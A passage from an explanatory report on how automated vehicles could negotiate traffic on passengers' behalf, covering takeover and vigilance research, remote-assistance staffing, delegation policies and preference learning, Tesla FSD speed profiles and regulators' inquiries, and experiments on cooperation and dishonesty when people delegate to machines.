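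*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because drivers' mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well they perform. A driver can brake within two seconds of an alarm without knowing what caused it. Negotiation demands more of the user than braking does, because the user has to compare possible maneuvers.

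Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, distinguishes where drivers look from whether they understand what is happening, want to step in and can handle the car, and notes that these develop at different rates. In her example, a driver is watching a film when the vehicle reaches unfamiliar roadworks and prompts the driver to look at the road. The driver glances at it and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or may just be going along with the request. The vehicle could check by asking which lane is open, but answering would take time and attention that the driver needs for the maneuver.

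Understanding a scene takes longer than reacting to it. In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed people animated clips of highway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road. Participants placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement leveled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgments of the other cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The task was harder than most negotiations would be, since a user judging one gap doesn't need to remember every car. Still, the user does need to judge relative speed, and a vehicle traveling at 50 km/h covers almost 100 meters in 7 seconds.

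These results do not transfer directly to passengers. A passenger never has to take the wheel or stabilize the car, so answering a question could take less time than a takeover. But passengers may also know less about the traffic when asked, because they have no driving duty. A test of Jansen's claim would have to measure how long passengers need to form a sensible opinion about a merge, which takeover experiments do not measure.

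### Watching for the next conflict

Users who keep watching the road need less time to catch up, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In an experiment Norman Mackworth reported in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and looking for occasional double steps. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Real roads are more varied than Mackworth's dial, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But as automated driving improves, users have fewer reasons to intervene, and their task becomes more like that of Mackworth's participants.

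If the vehicle announces each conflict, users can stop watching, but the announcements interrupt whatever they are doing instead. Users are also less prepared for the conflict than if they had been watching continuously.

The number of other road users also matters. Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm showed in 1988 that people can follow several identical objects moving among others on a screen, and the usual estimate from such experiments is about four at once. A passenger who is already looking should therefore be able to keep track of the cyclist, the delivery robot and the pedestrian at Jansen's crossing. Working out what each will do next is harder, and participants in these experiments do not have to do it.

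### When conflicts come close together

A user who can meet every deadline may still not have time for every conflict. The load condition compares the time that negotiation requires with the time available:

share of time occupied = conflicts per minute × minutes per exchange

Suppose a vehicle in dense city traffic meets four conflicts a minute, and each exchange with the user takes 10 seconds. Taking part in all of them would occupy 40 seconds of every minute, or 67% of the trip. Even with a third of the trip left over, some conflicts would arise before the user had finished with the previous one.

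If conflicts arrive at random and the user ignores any that begin during an exchange, the user waits an average of 15 seconds after each exchange for the next conflict. With 10-second exchanges, the user therefore handles one conflict every 25 seconds on average, or 2.4 of the four in an average minute. The other 40% are settled without the user, even though four exchanges would take only 40 seconds.

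| Traffic conflicts | Time needed to take part in all of them | Conflicts missed because the user is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Four a minute | 67% | 40% |
| One a minute | 17% | 14% |
| One every five minutes | 3% | 3% |

These rates are illustrative and assume that every exchange takes 10 seconds. The real rate depends on the street and on what counts as a conflict. *AgenticConflictLens* requires someone to brake or swerve visibly, which will give far fewer conflicts than counting every adjustment to another road user. Jansen's argument depends on the broader definition, because passengers may disagree with the vehicle about a gap even when nobody has to brake. An observer would therefore have to count the moments when a passenger would have wanted a say.

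The length of an exchange matters as much as the rate. At four conflicts a minute, one-second vetoes would occupy about 7% of the trip, while 30-second conversations would take two minutes for every minute of travel. The scaling claim is therefore stronger against the conversational interfaces that Jansen criticizes than against buttons. However, a veto takes one second only if the user already understands the situation.

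### One person for many vehicles

Operators of driverless services face a related problem, since their staff help whole fleets. Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can serve with a measure called fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it going again:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

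If a vehicle can drive for 300 seconds without help and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or the number of vehicles one person can handle, is 11. Each vehicle needs 30 seconds of attention in every 330, so eleven of them take up all of the person's time.

The formula thus gives the most vehicles a person could serve with perfect scheduling, no breaks and no time lost switching between them. If the person needs another 15 seconds to understand each new scene, the interaction time rises to 45 seconds and the fan-out falls below eight. In the city example, a vehicle with evenly spaced conflicts would drive for only 5 seconds between 10-second exchanges, so the fan-out would be 1.5 and one person could look after only one vehicle.

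Driverless services reach much higher numbers by asking for help only in exceptional cases. Seven companies, including Aurora (2026), described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the practice. Their assistants generally advise the vehicle while its software keeps control. At Motional, a robotaxi in an unusual situation typically stops, sends an assistant a description of the scene and proposes a plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. This is an approval interface like those of Walch and Pichen, except that the person giving approval is in an operations center and the vehicle is usually stationary or moving very slowly. Tesla is an exception, because its assistants may also drive a stuck vehicle at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

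Waymo's trained assistants do tasks ranging from checking whether a vehicle is clean to suggesting paths around obstacles. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", including both transmission and the assistant's work. The median one-way transmission delay is 150 milliseconds for centers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so the assistant's work probably takes most of the time. The vehicle keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. This supports Jansen's view of quick decisions, although Waymo's vehicles also request advice in situations that they could handle alone.

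Staffing figures give a rough idea of how rare human help must be. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles as of February 2026, or 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo has not disclosed its actual ratio, and the fleet total includes vehicles that are parked or charging. Mileage gives a better estimate. The fleet drove more than four million miles each week. With 70 assistants on duty at all times, Waymo had 11,760 hours of assistance a week, so each hour covered about 340 miles. If vehicles averaged 20 mph, each assistant covered about 17 moving vehicles at a time.

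One person could serve 17 vehicles with 30-second exchanges only if each vehicle drove for at least eight minutes between requests that need an answer. With 10-second exchanges, the minimum would be just under three minutes. The true interval is probably longer, because assistants also spend some of their time waiting for requests. Even the shorter minimum is more than ten times the 15 seconds between conflicts in the city example.

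The companies could settle this with figures, but all seven refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their assistants intervene. May Mobility argued that such numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a highly critical report on the industry from Markey's office, cites the refusals as a reason to doubt how autonomous the vehicles are. Because of the refusals, the best record of how often automated vehicles need human judgment remains secret.

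Waymo has grown since February. At the end of November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported a recall covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. In December, The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reported 4,000 in 15 US cities. Dividing these totals by February's 70 assistants would be misleading, since Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that it would adjust its staffing as they continued to fall.

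An average also doesn't show what happens when many vehicles need help at once. In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across major corridors. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask an assistant to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and the spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses, adding to the congestion. Staffing that was adequate on a normal day could not keep up when a single event caused many requests at once.

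In a comment on the outage, Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular vehicles first. An assistant who handles each vehicle as a separate case may not see which ones to move first. Users in separate vehicles would have the same difficulty, since each could make a sensible decision for one vehicle without freeing the street.

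Operators can reduce workload in ways a single user can't. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can add more, transfer work to another center or put fewer robotaxis on the road. To protect its assistants' attention, May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work and keeps phones out of reach. Motional trains its assistants for about 60 days. A passenger has no such training and may well be on the phone.

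Even with preparation, a human assistant can answer in time and still make the outcome worse. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Markey's office cites the case to dispute the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice.

### Decisions that users can still make

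Jansen's scaling argument is convincing for frequent conflicts that must be settled within a few seconds, but much weaker for decisions that are rare, slow or easy to reverse.

Overtaking on a quiet rural road can meet both conditions. A vehicle behind a slow van can keep following it until the user answers, so the question has no firm deadline. If a chance to overtake comes up every five minutes and the user takes 14.3 seconds to decide, as Pichen's participants did with the touchscreen, these decisions take up less than 5% of the trip. Users therefore have time to decide, but they can still approve a dangerous maneuver, as the accidents in Pichen's and Walch's experiments show.

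Users also have more time when the vehicle is stationary. If it has stopped for a pedestrian hesitating at the curb, a passenger who sees the pedestrian waving it on could tell the vehicle, which could check again before moving. Users similarly have time to choose where to stop for a pick-up, provided the vehicle can wait without blocking traffic. Motional's procedure also stops the vehicle first, which removes most of the time pressure.

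Designers can also make a late answer harmless by giving the vehicle a safe default. Aurora requires that its driverless trucks remain safe if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A passenger vehicle could keep its lane or leave a larger gap until the user says otherwise. Feng argues that the vehicle's planning must allow for unclear answers and silence, and that its safety limits must hold during the exchange. A user who then misses the deadline loses some influence but endangers no one. However, if users miss most deadlines, most decisions follow the default, and the people who chose it have more say over the driving than the users do.

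Reversible decisions are the easiest to leave to users. A passenger who asks for more distance to the car ahead can change the request a minute later, and the vehicle can act on it gradually. One request can also cover many later conflicts, so the passenger doesn't have to repeat it at every merge, but the vehicle has to work out whether the passenger meant "more distance" for this car only or for the rest of the trip.

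## Telling a proxy agent how to drive

One request can cover many later conflicts only if the vehicle stores it together with the situations it applies to. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman worked on standing instructions of this kind for uncrewed aircraft. In their 2007 article on delegation interfaces, the model is a supervisor briefing a capable subordinate. The supervisor can name a goal, give a full or partial plan, require or forbid particular methods, and state priorities, in as much detail as the job needs.

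### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman's prototype, Playbook, takes its name from team sports, where a short call stands for a routine every player has learned. The operator and the software share a model of the possible tasks, arranged as a tree. The operator calls a play by picking a task near the top, and can then move down the tree to constrain the play, for instance by requiring a certain route, ruling out an area or setting a deadline. The planning software fills in whatever the operator left open and checks that the constraints still allow a workable plan.

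In a car, a play called "pass slow vehicle" could cover following the vehicle, checking the oncoming lane, pulling out, passing and returning. A user might add "only on straight roads" and leave the rest to the software. Conduct-by-Wire also let drivers order a maneuver by name, but they had to repeat the order each time. A constrained play could apply to every slow vehicle on the trip.

In 2005, Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple version of Playbook with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which participants supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team. Depending on the experiment, participants could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both. People who could switch between plays and direct control performed better than people restricted to one, although their workload rose slightly.

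This is better evidence for mixing delegation with direct control than for delegation alone. When no play fitted the situation, participants could steer a robot themselves, which a passenger in a car without a steering wheel cannot do. Participants also watched the game throughout, while a passenger with a proxy agent may be asleep.

### What a delegation policy contains

Jansen's passenger wanted the vehicle to be assertive in light traffic and to keep large gaps near pedestrians. A person would understand this instruction immediately, but software needs several more facts before it can act on it.

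| Part of the policy | Example | What the software still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Arrive soon, but without hard braking | How much braking a second saved is worth |
| Limit | Keep at least 4 seconds from pedestrians | What to do if no maneuver satisfies the limit |
| Condition | Be more assertive in light traffic | How many vehicles count as light traffic |
| Reserved decision | Ask me before overtaking on a rural road | What to do until the user answers |

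Conditions can overlap. A street that is empty except for one pedestrian has light traffic but also calls for a large gap. The word "always" in Jansen's sentence gives the pedestrian priority, but users will often leave such words out, so the software needs its own rule, such as preferring the more cautious instruction.

An instruction such as "drive assertively in light traffic" requires a definition of light traffic. If the software defines it as fewer than five vehicles within 100 meters, the driving style could change every few seconds as a fifth vehicle comes and goes. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds. For example, the vehicle might become assertive when the count drops below four and stay that way until it rises above seven.

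A user's limits can add to the hard constraints but never loosen them. If the safety rules require 3 seconds between the vehicle and a pedestrian, the user can ask for 4 but not for 2. If the user asks for 10, the vehicle may never get across a busy street. The policy therefore has to state which of the user's own limits the agent may relax, and in what order, when no maneuver satisfies all of them.

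### Decisions that people want to keep

The survey by Zepf and colleagues is a rough guide to which decisions users would reserve for themselves. Five of its 14 functions concern driving or the trip. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 4 (full autonomy), the averages were 1.07 for starting to drive, 1.48 for overtaking, 1.71 for selecting a parking space, 1.72 for navigation and 1.73 for changing the driving mode. Respondents thus wanted a say in all five. The survey did not cover yielding, merging or the gap to a pedestrian, the decisions a proxy agent would make most often.

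Averages between 1 and 2 can also hide disagreement. Respondents could choose more than one level for each function. About a third of the 1,764 answers included level 0 and another 245 included level 4, so a default halfway between those levels would satisfy neither group.

Respondents also rated each function on twelve characteristics, including safety risk, urgency and privacy. Those who saw a higher safety or social risk in a function tended to want less autonomy for it. Zepf and colleagues trained five kinds of model to predict the right levels of autonomy from these ratings, then tested them on functions the models had not seen. The models scored between 39.1% and 39.7% on a measure that combines the share of predicted levels that were right with the share of right levels that were predicted. Predicting all five levels every time scored 37.5%, so the models would give a designer almost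 no help in predicting individual answers.

The models did better at ranking the 14 functions, with correlations of between 0.61 and 0.73 between the predicted and actual averages. A manufacturer could use such a model to guess that people will want more control over overtaking than over the ambient light, but it would still have to ask each user about overtaking.

### How a policy selects a maneuver

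Once the policy has its numbers, the agent can choose a maneuver in two steps. It first removes every option that violates a hard constraint or one of the user's limits. It then gives each remaining option a cost and picks the cheapest:

cost = delay weight × delay + braking weight × braking

Suppose a vehicle approaches a crossing as a pedestrian steps out, and the safety rules require a gap of 3 seconds. In maneuver A, the vehicle passes ahead of the pedestrian with a gap of 1.5 seconds. In maneuver B, it brakes late and crosses soon after the pedestrian. In maneuver C, it slows early and waits longer. The braking weight is 1.

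| Maneuver | Delay | Braking | Cost with a delay weight of 0.1 | Cost with a delay weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass ahead | not considered | not considered | removed by the 3-second rule | removed by the 3-second rule |
| B: brake late | 4 s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.4 + 2.5 = 2.9 | 2.0 + 2.5 = **4.5** |
| C: brake early | 9 s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.9 + 1.0 = **1.9** | 4.5 + 1.0 = 5.5 |

A patient passenger with a delay weight of 0.1 gets C, and a passenger in a hurry with a weight of 0.5 gets B. The choice switches from C to B at a weight of 0.3, where both maneuvers total 3.7. To implement Jansen's sentence, the agent could use 0.5 in light traffic and 0.1 otherwise, and the pedestrian rule would exclude A in both cases.

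The vehicle has to apply the rule before it compares the options, because a user who is impatient enough will always outweigh a fixed penalty for a small gap. Suppose A involves no delay or braking, and the designer gives it a penalty of 3 for the short gap instead of removing it. The patient passenger's vehicle still chooses C, because C's total of 1.9 is lower than A's 3. But for the passenger in a hurry, A's total of 3 is lower than B's 4.5, so the vehicle cuts in front of the pedestrian.

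The designer's choice of formula also affects which maneuver the vehicle picks. Hard braking feels disproportionately worse than gentle braking, so a designer could reasonably square the braking term. For the passenger in a hurry, B then has a penalty of 8.25 and C a penalty of 5.5, so the vehicle waits. This passenger would need a delay weight above 1.05 to get B. A user can therefore state a preference accurately and still get the wrong maneuver, because a weight has meaning only within a particular formula.

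### Where the weights come from

Few passengers could say whether their delay weight is 0.1 or 0.5, so driving profiles let them choose by name instead. The manufacturer stores a set of weights under each name, perhaps with a delay weight of 0.1 for "calm" and 0.5 for "fast", and the software looks up the set that the user picks.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Chandrayee Basu and colleagues investigated which driving style people would pick for an automated car. Participants drove in a simulator and later experienced several automated styles, including their own, a defensive one and an aggressive one. They tended to prefer a style more defensive than their own, but believed it was their own. If this holds on real roads, the calibration drive in Jansen's setup phase would make the vehicle drive too aggressively, and asking people to describe their driving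 might work better than recording it.

Profiles usually bundle preferences that users may want to set separately. A user who wants the car to merge briskly but leave cyclists a very large gap has to give up one of these preferences unless the manufacturer offers a profile with both.

Sliders separate the preferences again by letting users set each weight or limit themselves. But at the crossing, moving the slider for the delay weight from 0 to 0.29 would change nothing, while moving it to 0.31 would save five seconds and make the vehicle brake two and a half times as hard. Doubling both weights would have no effect, because only their ratio matters. Users are likely to adjust a slider until the vehicle's driving feels right in one situation and then be surprised by how it drives in the next.

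A slider works better if it sets a limit in a familiar unit, such as speed, although users can then choose something unsafe. Tesla's driver-assistance system in Europe let users set how far it could exceed the speed limit, up to 50%. Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that a Belgian pedestrian safety group recorded speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h road sections it tested. This figure does not show how much of the speeding was due to the control rather than other causes, such as misread signs.

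Users can give spoken instructions without specifying numbers. A language model turns a sentence into a policy change that specifies which parameter to adjust, by how much, under what condition and for how long. Other software then checks the change against the hard constraints. Talk2Drive, a system of this type that Can Cui and colleagues tested in a real car, responded to direct commands to go faster and to remarks about being in a hurry. Drivers took over up to 65.2% less often when the system remembered their earlier instructions than when it did not.

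When a vehicle misinterprets a spoken instruction, it typically gets the size or scope of the change wrong. "More distance" could mean an extra half second or an extra two seconds, and it could apply to the truck ahead, to all trucks or only while it rains tonight. A system that remembers instructions will repeat a wrong guess on later trips. The vehicle could read each rule back before storing it, which takes a few seconds but happens only once per rule.

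Ratings let users judge driving instead of describing it. The simplest version shows two maneuvers and asks which is better. A common model assumes that people usually choose the option with the lower cost, but make more mistakes when the costs are close:

probability of choosing B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(cost of B − cost of C))

At the crossing, a user with a delay weight of 0.5 would choose B 73% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.1 would choose it 27% of the time. If the agent initially considers both weights equally likely, it assigns a 73% probability to a weight of 0.5 after one vote for B. After three votes for B in equally informative comparisons, that probability rises to 95%.

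The agent learns nothing from a comparison that both kinds of user would answer the same way. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues therefore had the software select the comparisons it predicted would be most informative. In their simulated driving tasks (2017), the software learned the weights faster this way than from randomly selected comparisons. The method's weak point is that people may judge a clip on a screen differently from the same maneuver in a moving car, where they can feel the braking.

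Bayesian optimization also uses ratings, but it looks for a good setting directly. The software fits a curve to the ratings so far, with a margin of uncertainty that is wide where it has no data, and then tries the setting with the best prospect of beating the highest rating. Jansen and colleagues measured gains in trust and acceptance from tuning displays. Tuning the driving is harder because the software has to try settings that the user may dislike, and because the traffic differs each time. If a passenger gives a low rating because a truck cut in, the software will attribute the rating to the setting.

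Learning from overrides asks for no extra effort, because the agent treats each intervention as a correction. If the vehicle chooses C and the driver presses the accelerator to get B, a simple rule changes the delay weight in proportion to the difference:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (delay of C − delay of B)

With an old weight of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.35. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so a single press of the pedal would make the vehicle choose B at every similar crossing. At a learning rate of 0.01, the driver would have to intervene five times before the vehicle changed its choice. A designer has to decide whether annoying the user four more times is worse than letting the vehicle learn from a press that may have reflected only the circumstances of that moment.

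Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) applied a similar rule to a robot arm that people could push while it moved. People needed less effort to get this arm to do a task properly than they did with an arm that yielded to their pushes but didn't learn from them.

However, drivers override for many reasons that have nothing to do with their preferences. Someone may press the accelerator because a van is tailgating, a siren is approaching, or the pedestrian has waved the car on. If the model includes only delay and braking, the rule will treat all of these overrides as signs of impatience. In later work by Andreea Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, the robot estimates how well its model can explain a correction and learns less from it when the fit is poor. It may be simpler for a car to respond to an override by asking the driver, at the end of the trip, whether it should go sooner at crossings like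 that one.

Whichever method supplies the weights, they can become outdated. A commuter who liked to get home fast may now have a baby in the back seat, and months of old data will outweigh a week of new data. The agent could give older data less influence, but then it would also lose preferences that are stable but rarely relevant. If the influence halved every 30 days, a rating given in snow 360 days ago would count about one four-thousandth as much as a new one, and the user would have to teach the agent about snow again every year. A better approach would be to store such ratings with the conditions they apply to, and to ask the user when circumstances seem to have changed. The survey gives another reason to ask, since respondents wanted a say even in changes of driving mode.

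### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla already lets a very large number of users set driving preferences. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the user is still the driver and must supervise it. FSD does not negotiate with other vehicles as a proxy agent would, but its driving profiles show what happens to a preset preference on real roads.

InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reports that version 10.3 of Tesla's FSD test software offered an early set of driving profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. The last two let the car roll through stop signs, which is illegal, and in 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), forced a recall over it. Tesla had let users choose whether the car came to a full stop, which should have been a hard constraint.

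By April 2025, the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual listed two separate settings. Drivers could choose the Chill, Standard or Hurry profile, and they could set a "Max Speed Offset", the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit. A driver could therefore ask for frequent lane changes at a moderate speed.

Tesla merged the two settings in October 2025 with version 14 of the software. The release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, state that a more assertive profile now brings a higher maximum speed. The scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which had set the exact offset, now switches between profiles. Tesla also added a profile at each end of the range. A later edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* defines all five:

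- **Sloth** drives under the speed limit.
- **Chill** uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible.
- **Standard** drives at normal speed and adjusts to the flow of traffic.
- **Hurry** drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- **Mad Max** drives faster than Hurry, also with more frequent lane changes.

Only Sloth's definition refers to the speed limit. A driver cannot tell from these descriptions how fast Hurry will go on a road with a 50 km/h limit, which the old percentage would have shown.

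Many owners objected. According to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, they argued that profiles should determine the driving style and drivers should determine the speed. In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, essentially ruled out restoring the old setting and called it an "anti pattern", a programmer's term for a popular but bad solution. Tesla prefers to train the system to match the preferences of the people in the car. Not every car has lost the offset, since an August 2026 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for older Model S cars still lists it.

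Elluswamy has a point if a fixed percentage makes the car drive badly in traffic that moves at another speed. But a profile, unlike a percentage, may change in meaning with a software update. IT之家 describes owners who found Standard too fast and others whose cars drove below the limit in Mad Max. After version 14.2.1, a writer at the Tesla news site Teslarati found that Hurry seemed to stay within 10 mph of the limit on highways, and that switching down from Mad Max made the car brake abruptly. A user's chosen setting can therefore stop matching their unchanged preference because the manufacturer has changed what the setting does.

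This would also mislead an agent that learns from overrides. Some owners say they often switch FSD off because its speed is wrong. If an update has made Standard faster, the agent could infer from their interventions that these owners have become more cautious.

Defaults matter too, since many people never change them. Tesla made Sloth the default, and Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) argues that this spares first-time users the shock of a car that speeds as soon as they switch on FSD. But once a driver selects another profile, the car keeps it for the next drive. Someone who chooses Mad Max because of a late flight will still have it on the school run unless they remember to change it.

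Electrek's *Tesla brings back 'Mad Max' 'Full Self-Driving' mode that ignores speed limits* reported within a day of Mad Max's release that cars in this mode had rolled through stop signs and exceeded the speed limit by more than 15 mph. These were early sightings by users, so they don't show how often this happened. *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, recorded the mode only as a hazard because the article it assessed mentioned no accident or injury.

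On October 24, 2025, NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla about the mode (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*). The agency added that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic laws (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). On this view, choosing a profile that speeds shifts no responsibility from the driver to Tesla.

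This inquiry is separate from a formal investigation that NHTSA (2025) had opened on October 7, before Mad Max came out. That investigation covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern cars that drove through red lights or entered opposing lanes. In December, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a long list of questions that does not mention speed profiles or include speeding among the violations it lists. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for one of the questions to February 23, 2026.

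NHTSA does not seem to have announced any result of its inquiry into Mad Max. The formal investigation has no known outcome either, and UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* still mentioned it in October 2026 without giving one. NHTSA has raised a third investigation, into how FSD copes with glare, fog and dust, to a more serious stage, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) also began to consider a petition about speeding in school zones, but this covers about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis.

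Settings differ in other countries. In June 2026, The Driven listed only four profiles in the Australian version, without Mad Max. The European version still has the speed margin, but the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved an update that cut its maximum from 50% to 10%. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* adds that the margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. A driver in a hurry therefore has to ask for the extra speed again on every trip, which takes a few seconds but prevents the school-run problem.

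Germany's transport ministry had made the 10% cap one of its conditions for supporting EU-wide approval, which a committee will vote on in December 2026 at the earliest. Under that cap, a driver can still tell the car to do 33 km/h on a street with a limit of 30. Lautier reports that Sweden wants no margin above the speed limit.

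## What people choose when a machine acts for them

A delegation policy records what a user wanted when setting it, which may differ from what they would choose at the crossing. Stampf and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked drivers about the friend in the no-stopping zone. Proxy agents could make traffic more considerate if people set more considerate policies than they would follow on the spot. If people set more selfish ones, the agents would repeat that selfishness in every traffic conflict. Researchers have found both tendencies, though in very different experiments.

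### Deciding before the trip

The hopeful result comes from *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), which reports five computerized experiments with 1,225 volunteers in total. In the driving version, when a car stops, the person inside can turn on the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off to save energy. The choice is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all are selfish.

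According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans took part in the first experiment, each playing ten rounds with three other people without communicating. Half decided about the air conditioning when the car stopped, and half programmed the car in advance. Those who programmed the car were more likely to turn the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish or selfless they considered themselves. The difference was statistically significant, though not necessarily large.

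De Melo and colleagues investigated the cause in their second experiment and concluded that people pay less attention to short-term rewards, such as cool air, when they program a machine. This fits everyday experience, since people can weigh comfort against energy use more calmly when planning a trip at home than when sitting in a hot, stopped car.

Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that participants in the third experiment who could reprogram their cars during the game still cooperated more than those who decided directly. This matters for Jansen's proposal because his users can also revise their policies. In the fourth experiment, participants adjusted their programs to how the other players behaved, so a user who keeps meeting pushy vehicles might set a pushier policy. The same effect appeared in the fifth experiment, which used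 an abstract version of the dilemma without cars, and this suggests that the effect is not specific to driving.

USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports that people act less selfishly when they program a machine in advance. In it, Gratch explains that the team had expected more selfishness because of earlier work on human intermediaries. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* later also reported that participants cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle in advance.

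### Choosing an agent for a group

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied delegation in a game unrelated to traffic. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, each player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

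A group reaches the target if everyone pays 2 units per round, which leaves each player with 20. A player who pays nothing can keep all 40, but only if the other five pay 24 each. The researchers compared groups of people with groups of agents and with mixed groups.

| Condition | What participants did | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People only | Decided on every payment themselves | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
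| Delegate | Picked one of five ready-made agents | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Customize | Set the five parameters of an agent | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Mixed groups | Three people played alongside three agents | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

Three of the ready-made agents always paid the same amount (0, 2 or 4). The other two reacted to what the rest of the group had paid in the previous round. The "compensator" paid only if the others had paid 10 units or less, and the "reciprocal" agent paid only if they had paid at least 10. Participants saw letters instead of these names and could not change agents once the game began.

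More participants picked the reciprocal agent or the one that always paid 4, and fewer picked the one that never paid, than expected from a model based on how people play the game themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) reported that most participants said they wanted to maximize the group's chance of success rather than their own benefit.

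The samples are too small to conclude with much confidence that delegation helped. Groups that delegated succeeded in 20 of 23 cases, and groups that did not succeeded in 8 of 12. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of delegation would occur by chance about one time in six. The groups that did not delegate also came from an earlier experiment, so they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to delegation.

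Despite the higher success rate, most participants would have preferred to play the game themselves next time. Those who had customized an agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked a ready-made one.

The mixed groups, the closest parallel to mixed traffic, did no better than all-human groups. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players believed that people had paid more than agents, although the agents had paid slightly more. Human drivers might similarly blame automated vehicles for delays the vehicles did not cause.

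### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people were less honest when they delegated to AI. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

In one study, the researchers assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In another, with 801 people, about half of those offered a machine chose to use it. Honesty rates were almost the same in both studies.

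| How participants reported | What they had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each result | 95% |
| Rule-setting | Specify which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training by example | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of example reports | About 50% |
| Goal-setting | Turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

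A participant who cheats by setting rules has to enter something like "if I roll a 1, report a 6", while one using the dial can ask for profit and let the machine misreport the roll. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong because people do not have to see themselves as having asked for it.

Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because setting explicit rules also lowered honesty, from 95% to 75%. The researchers had not expected this drop. Some people apparently find it easier to lie when a machine reports for them, even if they dictate the lie word for word.

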